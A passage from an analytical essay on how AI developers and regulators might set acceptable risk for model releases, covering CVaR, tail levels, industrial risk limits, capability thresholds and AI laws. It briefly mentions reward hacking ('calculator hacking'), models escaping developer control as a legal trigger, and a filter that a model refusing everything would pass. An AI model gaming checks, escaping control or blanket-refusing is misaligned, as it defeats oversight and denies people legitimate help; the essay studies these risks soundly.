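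The failure matters when someone judges releases one at a time. Suppose developers make eleven full releases like the one in the example, with independent risks. Each has a value at risk of −100 at the 99 percent level, so each looks like a safe gain. But the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1.09 percent, just above the 1 percent of worst outcomes that the measure ignores. Value at risk for all eleven together is therefore 18,900, even though the separate figures add up to −1,100. A regulator who checked only the separate figures would approve every release. A company could exploit this by dividing one risky product into several smaller ones.

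Unlike value at risk, CVaR for a group of releases is never more than the sum of the individual CVaRs. Each of the eleven releases has a CVaR of 1,900 for the worst 1 percent. These add up to 20,900, while the joint CVaR is about 19,000. If a regulator limits the CVaR of each release, the sum of those limits is therefore also a limit on the joint CVaR.

*Subadditivity re–examined*, a discussion paper on financial risk, finds in theory and in simulations that value at risk is subadditive in most practical applications, and concludes that coherence alone is no reason to prefer a more complicated measure. That may be right for a portfolio of shares, whose losses come in all sizes. A model release is more like the cases where subadditivity fails, because nearly all of the loss comes from one event that is rarer than the chosen tail. Even if value at risk were always subadditive, it would be the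 same whether that event killed 50 people or millions.

When the largest losses are unknown, value at risk has the advantage of not depending on their size. In the earlier fat-tailed example, each larger size of catastrophe added 20 units to the expected harm of a full release. It adds 200 units to the average loss in the worst 10 percent of cases and 2,000 to the average in the worst 1 percent. The average value of a restricted release over the worst 10 percent falls from 40 with one size of catastrophe to 0 with three and −20 with four. CVaR is thus even more sensitive than expected harm to the largest loss that the developer counts. Value at risk at the 99 percent level stays at −100 for a full release however many sizes are counted, but only because it leaves out all the catastrophes.

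### The choice of tail level

The figures for the worst 10 percent match those in the previous section for a developer who thinks the catastrophe could be up to ten times more likely than estimated, because the two calculations are equivalent. Suppose a pessimist may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to ten, as long as the probabilities still add up to one. To make the average as bad as possible, the pessimist multiplies the probability of the worst outcome by ten, then moves on to the next worst, and so on. The new probabilities add up to one when the worst 10 percent of the original distribution is used up, so every better outcome gets a probability of zero. The pessimist's expected value therefore equals the average over the worst 10 percent.

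Mathematicians call this relationship duality. It makes CVaR a special case of maxmin expected utility, in which the set of distributions contains all those the pessimist may choose. Artzner and colleagues showed that every coherent measure can be produced from a set of scenarios, so the relationship extends to all of them. For CVaR over the worst 1 percent of outcomes, the pessimist may multiply probabilities by up to 100. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, which corresponds to a tail of about 4.8 percent.

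A developer who trusts the probabilities but wants protection against bad luck can therefore reach the same decision as one who is risk-neutral but distrusts the probabilities. A developer with both concerns has to account for both. If the probabilities may be ten times too low and the developer also wants to judge by the worst 10 percent of outcomes, the values are −1,900, −140 and 0, the same as for the worst 1 percent under the original probabilities. But a developer who chooses a 1 percent tail because the probabilities are unreliable, and then also raises the probabilities, counts the same doubt twice.

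Duality also leads to a simple formula for rare catastrophes. If an option brings a benefit *b* and has a probability *p* of a catastrophe that costs *D*, and *p* is smaller than the tail share *s*, then:

average value over the worst share *s* = *b* − (*p*/*s*) × *D*

Without the division by *s*, this would be the ordinary expected value. Judging by the worst 10 percent of outcomes multiplies only the expected loss from the catastrophe by 10, and judging by the worst 1 percent multiplies it by 100. A developer would get the same numbers by using expected value and treating the catastrophe as 10 or 100 times as bad. Choosing a tail level is therefore a value judgement about how many units of ordinary benefit should outweigh one unit of catastrophic loss.

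CVaR often doesn't distinguish a moderate disaster from an extreme one. A 1 percent chance of losing 2,000 and a 0.1 percent chance of losing 20,000 both have an average loss of 2,000 in the worst 1 percent of outcomes. To rank the larger loss as worse, a developer would have to use a smaller tail. In the worst 0.1 percent of outcomes, the averages are 2,000 and 20,000. For a catastrophe with a one-in-a-million chance, the tail would have to be close to one in a million too, and to choose it well the developer would need to know roughly how likely the catastrophe is, which it doesn't.

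Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that no field that uses CVaR has a generally accepted procedure for choosing the tail level. People usually take the level from a regulation or try several values to see how much the result changes. Studies of energy systems, for example, often use tails between 10 percent and 1 percent. Researchers have also estimated the level that best fits the gambles people choose in experiments, but those choices are weak grounds for deciding how much risk a company may impose on others.

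### Whether tail aversion is rational

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility gives CVaR for one particular choice of its risk function *r*. The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each step up to the next better outcome, multiplied by *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. For CVaR, *r* is zero for every probability up to 1 − *s* and then rises in a straight line to one. For the worst 1 percent, *r*(0.999) is 0.9, so a full release is worth −19,900 + 0.9 × 20,000 = −1,900, as before.

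The flat part of this function causes a problem that more moderate forms of risk aversion avoid. Suppose one model is certain to bring 60 units of benefit, and another brings either 60 or 600 with equal chances. Their averages over the worst 1 percent are both 60, so a developer who used only CVaR would be indifferent between them. Yet the second model is never worse and is much better half the time. Liang and Yu avoid this by combining the two criteria, with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

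combined risk = (1 − λ) × expected loss + λ × CVaR

With equal weights and a 1 percent tail, a full release has a combined value of −910 and a restricted release −41, so the developer still withholds the model. The combination takes some account of outcomes outside the tail, but somebody has to choose the weighting as well as the tail percentage.

A deeper objection is that CVaR violates the independence axiom, under which a possibility that is the same for two options should not affect their ranking. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a rival will release a similar model first, in which case everyone gets 100 units whatever the developer does. Otherwise the developer faces the original choice between a restricted release and withholding. In the original choice, judged by the worst 1 percent of outcomes, a restricted release is worth −140 and withholding is worth 0, so the developer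 withholds. Adding the possible rival release makes the developer's own release ten times less likely to cause a catastrophe. The restricted release is then worth 40 and withholding is still worth 0, so the developer releases the model.

The reversal also makes the developer inconsistent over time. At the start, it plans to make a restricted release if the rival drops out. When the rival drops out, withholding has the better CVaR, so the developer abandons its plan even though it has learned nothing new about its model.

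Buchak, who thinks people should judge sequences of choices as a whole, can reply that the developer should carry out the original plan. A cautious person may reasonably care about the overall range of results, including the chance that things go badly at all. But the developer would then have to release the model even though, on the day of the decision, releasing looks worse than withholding by its own criterion. That would be hard to defend to the public, who would face the full risk of the release and get nothing from the rival's model that never appeared.

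Another response is to work backwards from the last decision. *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2002) extends coherent measures to several periods, with new information arriving between them, and presents special cases that can be calculated step by step in this way. In the example, the developer would first work out that it will withhold if the rival drops out, and would plan accordingly. This removes the inconsistency but can make the developer much more cautious. Averaging over the worst 1 percent at each of two successive stages can give a catastrophe up to 10,000 times its ordinary weight.

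Defenders of expected utility have a simpler solution, at least for catastrophes rarer than the tail. The developer can multiply the severity of the catastrophe by 100 and then maximise expected value. A restricted release is again worth −140, and the developer withholds the model with or without the rival. The developer would have to argue openly that a death in a catastrophe should count as much as 100 deaths in ordinary accidents, perhaps because a society can recover from the accidents. Many people would find a factor of 100 hard to justify, but a developer who adopts a 1 percent tail makes the same judgement less openly.

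### Uses in AI research

Researchers have applied CVaR to AI models, but mainly to the worst responses or task results. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to limit how toxic a model's worst responses are. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and an automatic scorer rates them. The system discards every response that scores above a cut-off and declines to answer if none is left. To set the cut-off, the researchers need a sample of prompts whose responses people have rated for toxicity. For each prompt, they take the remaining response that people rated most toxic, then average these ratings over the worst prompts. They choose the loosest cut-off at which an upper confidence bound on this average stays below a target.

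They tested the method on 10,000 prompts, with 40 responses to each from Llama 2 7B, a small and now outdated model. They used 60 percent of the prompts to set the cut-off and the rest to check it. The tails were the worst 50, 25 and 10 percent, and the targets ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. The measured averages stayed within the targets. However, the "human" ratings came from an existing toxicity classifier, and the automatic scorers were deliberately biased versions of it. The less a scorer agreed with the classifier, the more responses the model had to generate before one was acceptable.

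The guarantee for the main version of the method holds only as the number of prompts becomes very large, and only if later prompts resemble the sample, which attackers' prompts would not. The method also counts a refusal as harmless, so a model that refused everything would meet any target. Even the smallest tail contained about 600 of the 6,000 prompts used to set the cut-off, so the experiment provides little information about very rare responses.

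Liu and colleagues use CVaR in training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models, raises the average score that a reward model gives to responses, so many very good responses can make up for a few terrible ones. Liu and colleagues instead raise the average score of the worst share of responses to each prompt. They train a single model whose tail level can be changed afterwards, so it could be more cautious in medicine than in creative writing.

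In the main experiments, they trained Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on tails of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent and tested it on levels in between. One task measured safety across 19 categories of harm, with higher scores for safer responses. Over the worst 20 percent of responses, the adjustable model averaged 8.54, close to the 8.58 of a model trained specifically for that level. A model trained for the worst 90 percent, which is close to ordinary training, averaged only 5.57. Over the worst 80 percent, the gap was much smaller, with that model scoring 8.74 and the adjustable model 9.19. Training for something close to the average can therefore leave a weakness in the worst responses that has little effect on the average score.

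Liu and colleagues used reward models and another language model for scoring, and they acknowledge that human evaluation would be a valuable further check. They also warn that someone could misuse the adjustable setting to make a model less cautious, and they recommend restricting the setting to a validated range for high-stakes uses.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a deployment decision. Its framework, for companies that want to use an AI agent for a particular job, looks for the cheapest arrangement of human review that meets a reliability target, then tests that arrangement on new cases. In a study of 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without human review, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. To qualify for a 76 percent target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6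 percent, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted its errors. The calculation assumes that reviewers are right 90 percent of the time.

CVaR is an optional addition to this framework for jobs in which some failures are much worse than others. The company defines a loss for each case, such as the cost of recovering from a mistake, and chooses a tail level and a maximum CVaR before seeing the test results. An arrangement passes only if an upper confidence bound on its CVaR is below the maximum. The clinical study tested reliability and did not use CVaR. Its final test had 375 cases, so the worst 1 percent would have been about four cases. Chatrath and colleagues recommend reporting how many cases lie in the tail. If there are too few for a precise bound, they recommend a verdict of "insufficient evidence" rather than a looser limit.

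That warning is important because an estimate from a small sample can be badly wrong without looking uncertain. If each of the 375 cases had the same distribution of losses as the full release, there would be a 69 percent chance of seeing no catastrophe, and the estimated CVaR for the worst 1 percent would then be −100. With one catastrophe, the estimate would be about 5,200. The true figure of 1,900 lies between the two, so no sample of this size could produce it. The framework's confidence bound doesn't solve the problem, because it comes from resampling the observed cases. If they include no catastrophe, the resampled sets don't either, and the bound is also −100.

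*Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) shows how to bound the tail risk of one distribution using another that differs from it by a known amount, which may help when data are scarce. A developer could try to bound the risk in deployment this way using inexpensive tests, but small differences between the distributions can have large effects in the tail. If the two distributions disagree about only 0.1 percent of outcomes, their averages over the worst 1 percent can differ by a tenth of the range of losses. The developer would also need a reason to believe the difference is that small.

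These methods are also hard to use for catastrophes because their tails consist of responses or tasks. If a model answers a million queries a day, the worst 1 percent is 10,000 responses. A one-in-a-million response with the maximum toxicity score of 1 raises their average by just 0.0001. The model could stay well within a target of 0.15 while giving someone instructions for a weapon every day. And because the scale stops at 1, the instructions can't score much higher than a vicious insult.

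For a release decision, the loss would have to be the total harm to society over a year or over the model's life. Nobody can sample that loss thousands of times, so a developer would have to calculate its distribution from estimates of every step from a use of the model to the harm, and the CVaR would be only as accurate as those estimates.

### Laboratories and regulators

No AI laboratory or regulator appears to have publicly used CVaR to decide whether to release a model, although a laboratory could do so privately. Ziosi and colleagues write that risk management standards offer several techniques for choosing between options such as deployment, delay and restriction, but that their suitability for frontier AI is largely untested. Some companies refer briefly to costs and benefits. Meta's 2025 framework pairs risk assessments with benefit assessments, and Anthropic's 2025 framework weighs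 risks and benefits when it defines deployment standards. These approaches are closer to calculating expected value than to averaging over the tail, as CVaR does.

Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it is hard to apply to harms that nobody can quantify. This criticism would also apply to CVaR, which needs the same probabilities and losses and gives more weight to the least certain ones. A laboratory that adopted CVaR would at least have to choose a tail level before seeing the results, as Chatrath and colleagues require. In the release example, a restricted release is worth 20 units over the worst 5 percent of outcomes and about −7 over the worst 3 percent, so a developer who chose the level afterwards could justify either releasing the model or withholding it.

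## Numerical limits on acceptable risk, in industry and in AI law

Regulators of aircraft, reactors and chemical plants usually set their criteria before they see an operator's results. Many use a risk threshold, a stated limit on the likelihood of harm of a given severity. For example, a regulator might set a plant's limit at an average of one accident killing 50 or more people every 5,000 years.

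Unlike expected value or CVaR, a threshold leaves benefits out of the final comparison. In the release example, the chance of a catastrophe was 0.001 for a full release and 0.0001 for a restricted one. If those are yearly chances, a limit of 0.0001 a year rules out the full release and barely allows the restricted one, whether the model would bring 100 units of benefit or a million. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) advise considering benefits when setting a threshold. A developer that later applies the threshold only checks whether its risk estimate is low enough, so it can't argue on the day of release that the model is too useful to hold back.

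### Large accidents and the slope of the limit

A regulator that worries about accidents of every size needs a limit for each. It can draw them as one line on a graph, with a number of deaths *N* on the horizontal axis and, on the vertical axis, the yearly frequency *F* of accidents that kill at least that many people. Engineers call this an F-N curve. A common form for the limit is:

maximum frequency of accidents with *N* or more deaths = *A* / *N*^*k*

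On logarithmic scales, the line is straight with a slope of −*k*, and the constant *A* sets its height.

The first row of the table below is a limit that Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposed in 2001. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The other rows extrapolate that limit to larger accidents, using two different slopes.

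| Deaths in one accident | Maximum yearly frequency, slope −1 | Maximum yearly frequency, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 5 million or more | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 50 trillion |

With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. The regulator is neutral about the size of accidents, because it treats one accident with 500 deaths like ten accidents with 50 deaths each. With a slope of −2, the regulator is averse to large accidents, because it treats the 500-death accident like a hundred of the smaller ones.

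A drawback of a neutral limit is that it doesn't bound the expected deaths from catastrophes. If a plant's risk exactly follows the line with slope −1, accidents that kill between 50 and 500 people cause as many expected deaths a year as those that kill between 500 and 5,000, and the same is true of each further tenfold range. The total therefore keeps growing with the size of the largest accident included, as in the earlier fat-tailed example. Along the steeper line, each tenfold range adds only a tenth as many expected deaths as the one before, so the total stays bounded.

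Regulators disagree about how steeply the allowed probability of an accident should fall as the number of deaths rises. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear limit, which allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for accidents with 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000. This probability falls with the square of the number of deaths, a slope of −2, not exponentially as they say. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, assumed a slope of −1 for major chemical sites in Britain. HSE told inspectors to judge sites by expected deaths because research had questioned explicit aversion to large accidents. The choice of slope has a modest effect for chemical plants, since few could kill more than several thousand people. For an AI model that might contribute to a pandemic with 5 million deaths, lines with these two slopes differ by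 a factor of 100,000.

### Limits in aviation, nuclear power and British workplaces

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failures of aircraft systems by severity and limits the average probability per flight hour of each class. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets the limit at about 1 in 100,000 for a major failure, which significantly reduces safety margins and may injure people. The limit is about 1 in 10 million for a hazardous failure, which may kill a small number of people, and about 1 in a billion for a catastrophic failure, which kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. At 1 in a billion, nobody should expect the failure during the entire working life of all aircraft of that type.

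Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure by dividing an overall accident target among individual failures. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems had been responsible for about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours. Regulators set a target of less than one. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 different failures that could cause a fatal accident, and allotted each a hundredth of the target. The limit for a single failure therefore depends on a rough guess about how many such failures there are.

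The FAA treats a calculated probability as supporting evidence that may not be sufficient, because the calculations are uncertain. It also requires designers to assume that any single component will fail, regardless of the probability, and to ensure that no such failure is catastrophic. A similar rule for AI would forbid a developer to rely on one safeguard, such as training a model to refuse, wherever the failure of that safeguard could lead to a catastrophe.

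The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets its safety goals by comparison with other dangers. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the goal is 1 in 2 million. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, also gives two annual limits for the reactor itself, 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in a million for a large release of radioactive material. If every plant only just met the first figure, a country with 100 reactors would expect core damage about once a century. The paper describes such figures as requirements, but the NRC has told its staff that its safety goals are "goals" and not limits.

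Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses two limits for an individual's yearly risk of death. It regards a risk above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as unacceptable in nearly all circumstances, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between them, an operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

The ALARP rule comes from a legal test, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies to British reactors. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) explains that the operator compares the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The operator may leave out a safety measure only if it can show that this sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The courts have never defined "grossly". For high risks, ONR starts from a disproportion factor of 10, which it took from evidence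 at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor.

The withdrawn HSE guidance put the value of preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. With a disproportion factor of 10, an operator would have to pay up to £16.5 million for a measure that prevents one expected death. A developer whose model was just below the risk limit could stop there under a simple threshold, but ALARP would still require it to add another filter unless the cost was far out of proportion to the risk removed.

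Inspectors seldom do this arithmetic. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, they settle the great majority of cases by referring to established good practice, and use cost-benefit analysis to help with complex or novel hazards. AI developers have had only a few years to establish good practice, so more of their cases would need the harder judgement that such hazards require. Koessler and colleagues report complaints that the rule is vague, makes people too cautious and stifles innovation. HSE was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors in 2025, but did not intend to change the principles behind its levels of tolerable risk.

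### Converting a limit into a failure rate

An AI developer can't test directly for catastrophes per year, but it can try to measure how often a model fails. Rearranging the chain from a single use to a harm gives the highest failure rate that a limit permits:

maximum failure rate = yearly limit on catastrophes / (relevant uses a year × probability that a failure leads to a catastrophe)

Suppose the limit is 0.0001 catastrophes a year, or one in 10,000 years. Users send the model ten billion relevant queries a year, meaning queries on subjects where the failure could occur, and each failure has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a catastrophe:

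0.0001 / (10,000,000,000 × 0.000001) = 0.00000001

The model may fail on at most one in 100 million relevant queries. That still allows about 100 failures a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. An ordinary test of a few thousand queries is far too small to establish a rate that low.

The result depends heavily on the one-in-a-million figure, which is the hardest input to measure. If a failure had a 1-in-10,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, the permitted rate would fall to one in 10 billion, or a single failure a year. If the chance were one in a billion, the model could fail once in 100,000 queries. The exact limit matters much less, since replacing it with HSE's 1 in 5,000 would only double the permitted rate, from one in 100 million to one in 50 million.

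A developer who is unsure of this probability should average the possible values, weighted by how likely each is, rather than pick a figure in the middle. If it gives equal odds to 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000, the average is about 1 in 20,000. The permitted failure rate is then about 1 in 5 billion, which is much closer to the stricter limit implied by 1 in 10,000 than to the looser one implied by 1 in 1 million.

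Safeguards outside the model can make the target easier to reach. If monitoring stopped 99 percent of the people who would otherwise turn a harmful answer into a catastrophe, the permitted failure rate would rise from one in 100 million to one in a million. The developer would need evidence that the monitoring works that well against people trying to evade it.

The calculation also gives the whole limit to one kind of failure in one model. If there were 100 kinds, as the aviation regulators assumed, and each got an equal share, the permitted rate for each would be one in 10 billion. Risk also adds up across companies. If ten developers each used up an annual limit of 0.0001, their combined risk would be about one catastrophe in 1,000 years. Koessler and colleagues cite US rules for rocket launches, which once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast.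 Regulators replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same but let operators divide it as they liked.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Most AI developers avoid such calculations and use capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a specified ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards or stops a release if a model has it. Developers can test for an ability before release without estimating how many people would try to misuse it.

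Koessler and colleagues regard capability as a useful but imperfect proxy for risk, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well society can defend itself. A company that considers only capability may set its threshold too low and hold back a model that hardly anyone could exploit. It may also accept far more risk in one area than in another without noticing, because hacking and persuasion abilities have no common unit. Risk thresholds can use the same unit for both, such as expected deaths.

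Stating the acceptable risk in advance also makes it harder for a company to accept whatever estimate it later sees. But the company may respond by producing a lower estimate. Koessler and colleagues admit this and suggest having outsiders check the figures, or splitting an estimate among several assessors. For a biological attack, separate assessors could judge how much a model helps with each stage, from having the idea to acquiring, producing, formulating and releasing a pathogen. No single assessor would then control the final number, although whoever combines their answers would still have some freedom.

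The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies and governments each hold information that the other lacks. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would choose an acceptable level of risk, trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then work out which level of ability would push the risk above the limit without added safeguards.

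In an invented example, the limit is 0.0001 biological attacks a year. Analysts estimate that a model that can only summarise published methods would add 0.00001 attacks a year, while one that can also correct a novice's failed experiments would add 0.001. The capability threshold then belongs between these two abilities, and the developer tests new models for the second.

This approach moves the difficult estimate to a time when no finished model is waiting for release, which should reduce the pressure to get a convenient answer, but it does not make the estimate better. A model that clearly passes its capability test may look safe by a wide margin even if the analysts were wrong by a factor of 100 about what that capability can lead to. Koessler and colleagues accept that, for now, neither use of a risk threshold should determine a decision. Exceeding a threshold could instead require a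 company to inform its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society rated statements in autumn 2024, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average was 1.22 for letting risk thresholds inform deployment decisions, but exactly 0 for a strict rule against deploying a model above the threshold. Respondents also tended to agree that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44) and that reliable methods of estimating risk are lacking (1.23).

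Respondents agreed less strongly, with an average of 0.56, that risk thresholds should be used to set capability thresholds, which is the central recommendation of Koessler and colleagues. On a similar statement, respondents from companies averaged −0.08, close to neutral, while the others averaged 0.70. Schuett and colleagues caution that the survey may have suggested to respondents that thresholds are desirable, since it never asked whether they are. The invitations also went mainly to a network of policy experts, so the averages don't represent everyone who works on AI.

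Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, take a more flexible approach, based on a meeting of experts in Oxford. They propose sorting models into tiers by expected harm and attaching safeguards to each tier in advance. The tiers would be based on numerical estimates where possible. For harms that nobody can quantify, developers would describe representative scenarios and assess how much of each has come about. If that was also impossible, they would use capabilities instead. Tiers based strictly on expected harm would give large accidents no extra weight, like a limit with a slope of −1. A regulator more averse to catastrophes would have to add that weight.

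Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is a good place to start using numbers, because companies already report many attacks and small incidents are likely to come before large ones. ONR is more sceptical about using numbers for deliberate harm. It does not apply its numerical framework to the security of nuclear sites, because an "intelligent adversary", unlike a failing pump, plans around the defences. The two positions can be reconciled, because common fraud and ransomware have a measurable frequency even though criminals adapt, whereas a first successful attack of a new kind has none. Numerical limits are therefore most practical for common kinds of AI misuse, which matter least to tail risk.

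### What the laws and bills require

Several AI laws set precise numerical thresholds, but usually for the severity of a catastrophe rather than its acceptable probability. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, an autonomous cyberattack or escape from the developer's control.

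HSE's limit also applies to accidents that kill fifty people, but it sets a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. California's statute describes the risk only as "foreseeable" and "material", without giving a probability. A developer that estimated the risk at 1 in 5,000 a year and one that estimated it at one in a million could therefore both argue that it was immaterial.

SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how they reduce the risks and how they review both before deployment. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, but it does not approve releases or set the thresholds. A company with a lax framework could therefore comply fully while accepting a high risk, but the framework would be public.

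New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that prohibited deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Courts could have interpreted "unreasonable" as requiring them to weigh a model's risks against its benefits and the cost of further safeguards, much as British courts do under ALARP. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law, which relies on published frameworks and incident reports.

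The European Union gives more attention to how a company reaches its decision. The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the safety chapter must write down its acceptance criteria, the conditions under which it will regard each systemic risk and the overall risk as acceptable.

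For the main risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control, these criteria must include measurable risk tiers. The company must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The Code relies mainly on capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommended, but it doesn't require the company to derive them from a stated level of risk. The company must justify its tiers, though the Code sets no numerical limit that all companies must meet.

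The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for errors in the assessment, later improvements in the model's abilities and safeguards that may fail. It doesn't specify the size of the margin, but a developer could base it on its own past errors. After an error like the 21-fold one for calculator hacking, a developer with a limit of one failure in 100 million queries might aim for one in 2.1 billion. That margin would cover another error of the same size, but not a larger one.

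Under the Code, a company may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Nobody has to approve this judgement before the release, but the European Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict their access to the market since August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*.

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate AI, and none had become law. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would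 set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

Liability could lead a developer to take harm to others into account even without an official limit on risk. It works less well for the largest catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

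Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Politico obtained in October 2026. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if the model could cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure about 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would have 72 hours after an assessment to report such a danger to the Commerce Department. The department would then have to present its evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to stop the release.

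A trigger based on what a model "could" cause would be very broad on its own, because almost any capable model has some tiny chance of contributing to 50 deaths. The draft narrows it by requiring the government to show an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). That requirement could be very hard to meet, depending on how judges read "imminent". A model with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year would exceed a limit of 0.0001 by a factor of 100, but a judge might well decide that a disaster expected once in a century is not imminent.

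For rare failures, who has the burden of proof can matter more than how the criterion is worded. Suppose a model has passed 1,000 tests without a failure, and the limit is one failure in 100 million. Neither the developer nor the government can show whether the model meets the limit. The model could not be released under a law that requires approval and applies this limit strictly, but the developer could release it under Anthropic's draft. Behrens and Özcan find that in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and the company must show that its product is safe enough. A law that makes the government prove danger would reverse that practice.

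Both arrangements have drawbacks. A regulator that demanded proof of a one-in-100-million failure rate might block every capable model, including ones that would save lives, because no developer could supply the proof. It would probably have to accept weaker evidence, such as tests of individual safeguards combined with an argument about how they work together. The burden of proof that Anthropic's draft places on the government is harder to defend for tail risks, because the clearest evidence that a model can cause a catastrophe may not appear until it causes one, and the developer knows far more about the model than the Commerce Department does.

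### Who may accept a risk for other people

Some critics object to companies choosing thresholds at all. The acceptable level of risk depends on how much weight to give to large accidents, to future generations and to benefits that may go to people other than those in danger, and engineering tests cannot settle these questions. A company also has a reason to choose a lenient limit, because it earns money from a release while most of the possible victims are outsiders. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, and Caputo and colleagues describe the choice as a political one that governments have so far left to companies.

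The survey found strong support for this view. The statement that companies alone should set thresholds scored an average of −1.43, the lowest of all 98 statements. But respondents didn't want governments to set them alone either (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, researchers, civil society and affected people (1.08).

Companies can reply that they have to make decisions while governments have set no limit. Releasing a model means accepting its risk, with or without a written number, and a published threshold at least gives the public something to dispute. Koessler and colleagues accept this as an interim answer and encourage companies to start experimenting with thresholds. But a limit chosen by industry could become the starting point for the law. This might happen with Anthropic's draft, whose figures closely match those in California's statute. Congress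 could easily adopt them without asking whether 50 deaths is the right place to begin.

A government setting its own limit would find little agreement among existing ones. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. A government could instead base its limit on risks people already accept, such as driving. But that is a weak justification for imposing a risk on people who never chose it, and surveyed experts were neutral about this method (−0.02). Regulators can also weigh costs against benefits, as the shipping industry has done using company revenue as the measure of benefits. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of scientific discoveries and count some harmful uses as benefits.

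British nuclear policy shows how a government can involve the public in choosing risk limits. Sir Frank Layfield, the inspector for the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the authorities explain the risks they were accepting. The Health and Safety Executive responded in 1988 by publishing a document that compared nuclear risks with others and set out how it controlled them. It later extended the approach to other industries and received more than 150 responses to a draft, most of them generally favourable. People who answer such consultations are not a cross-section of the public, but they could see the proposed numbers and object to them.

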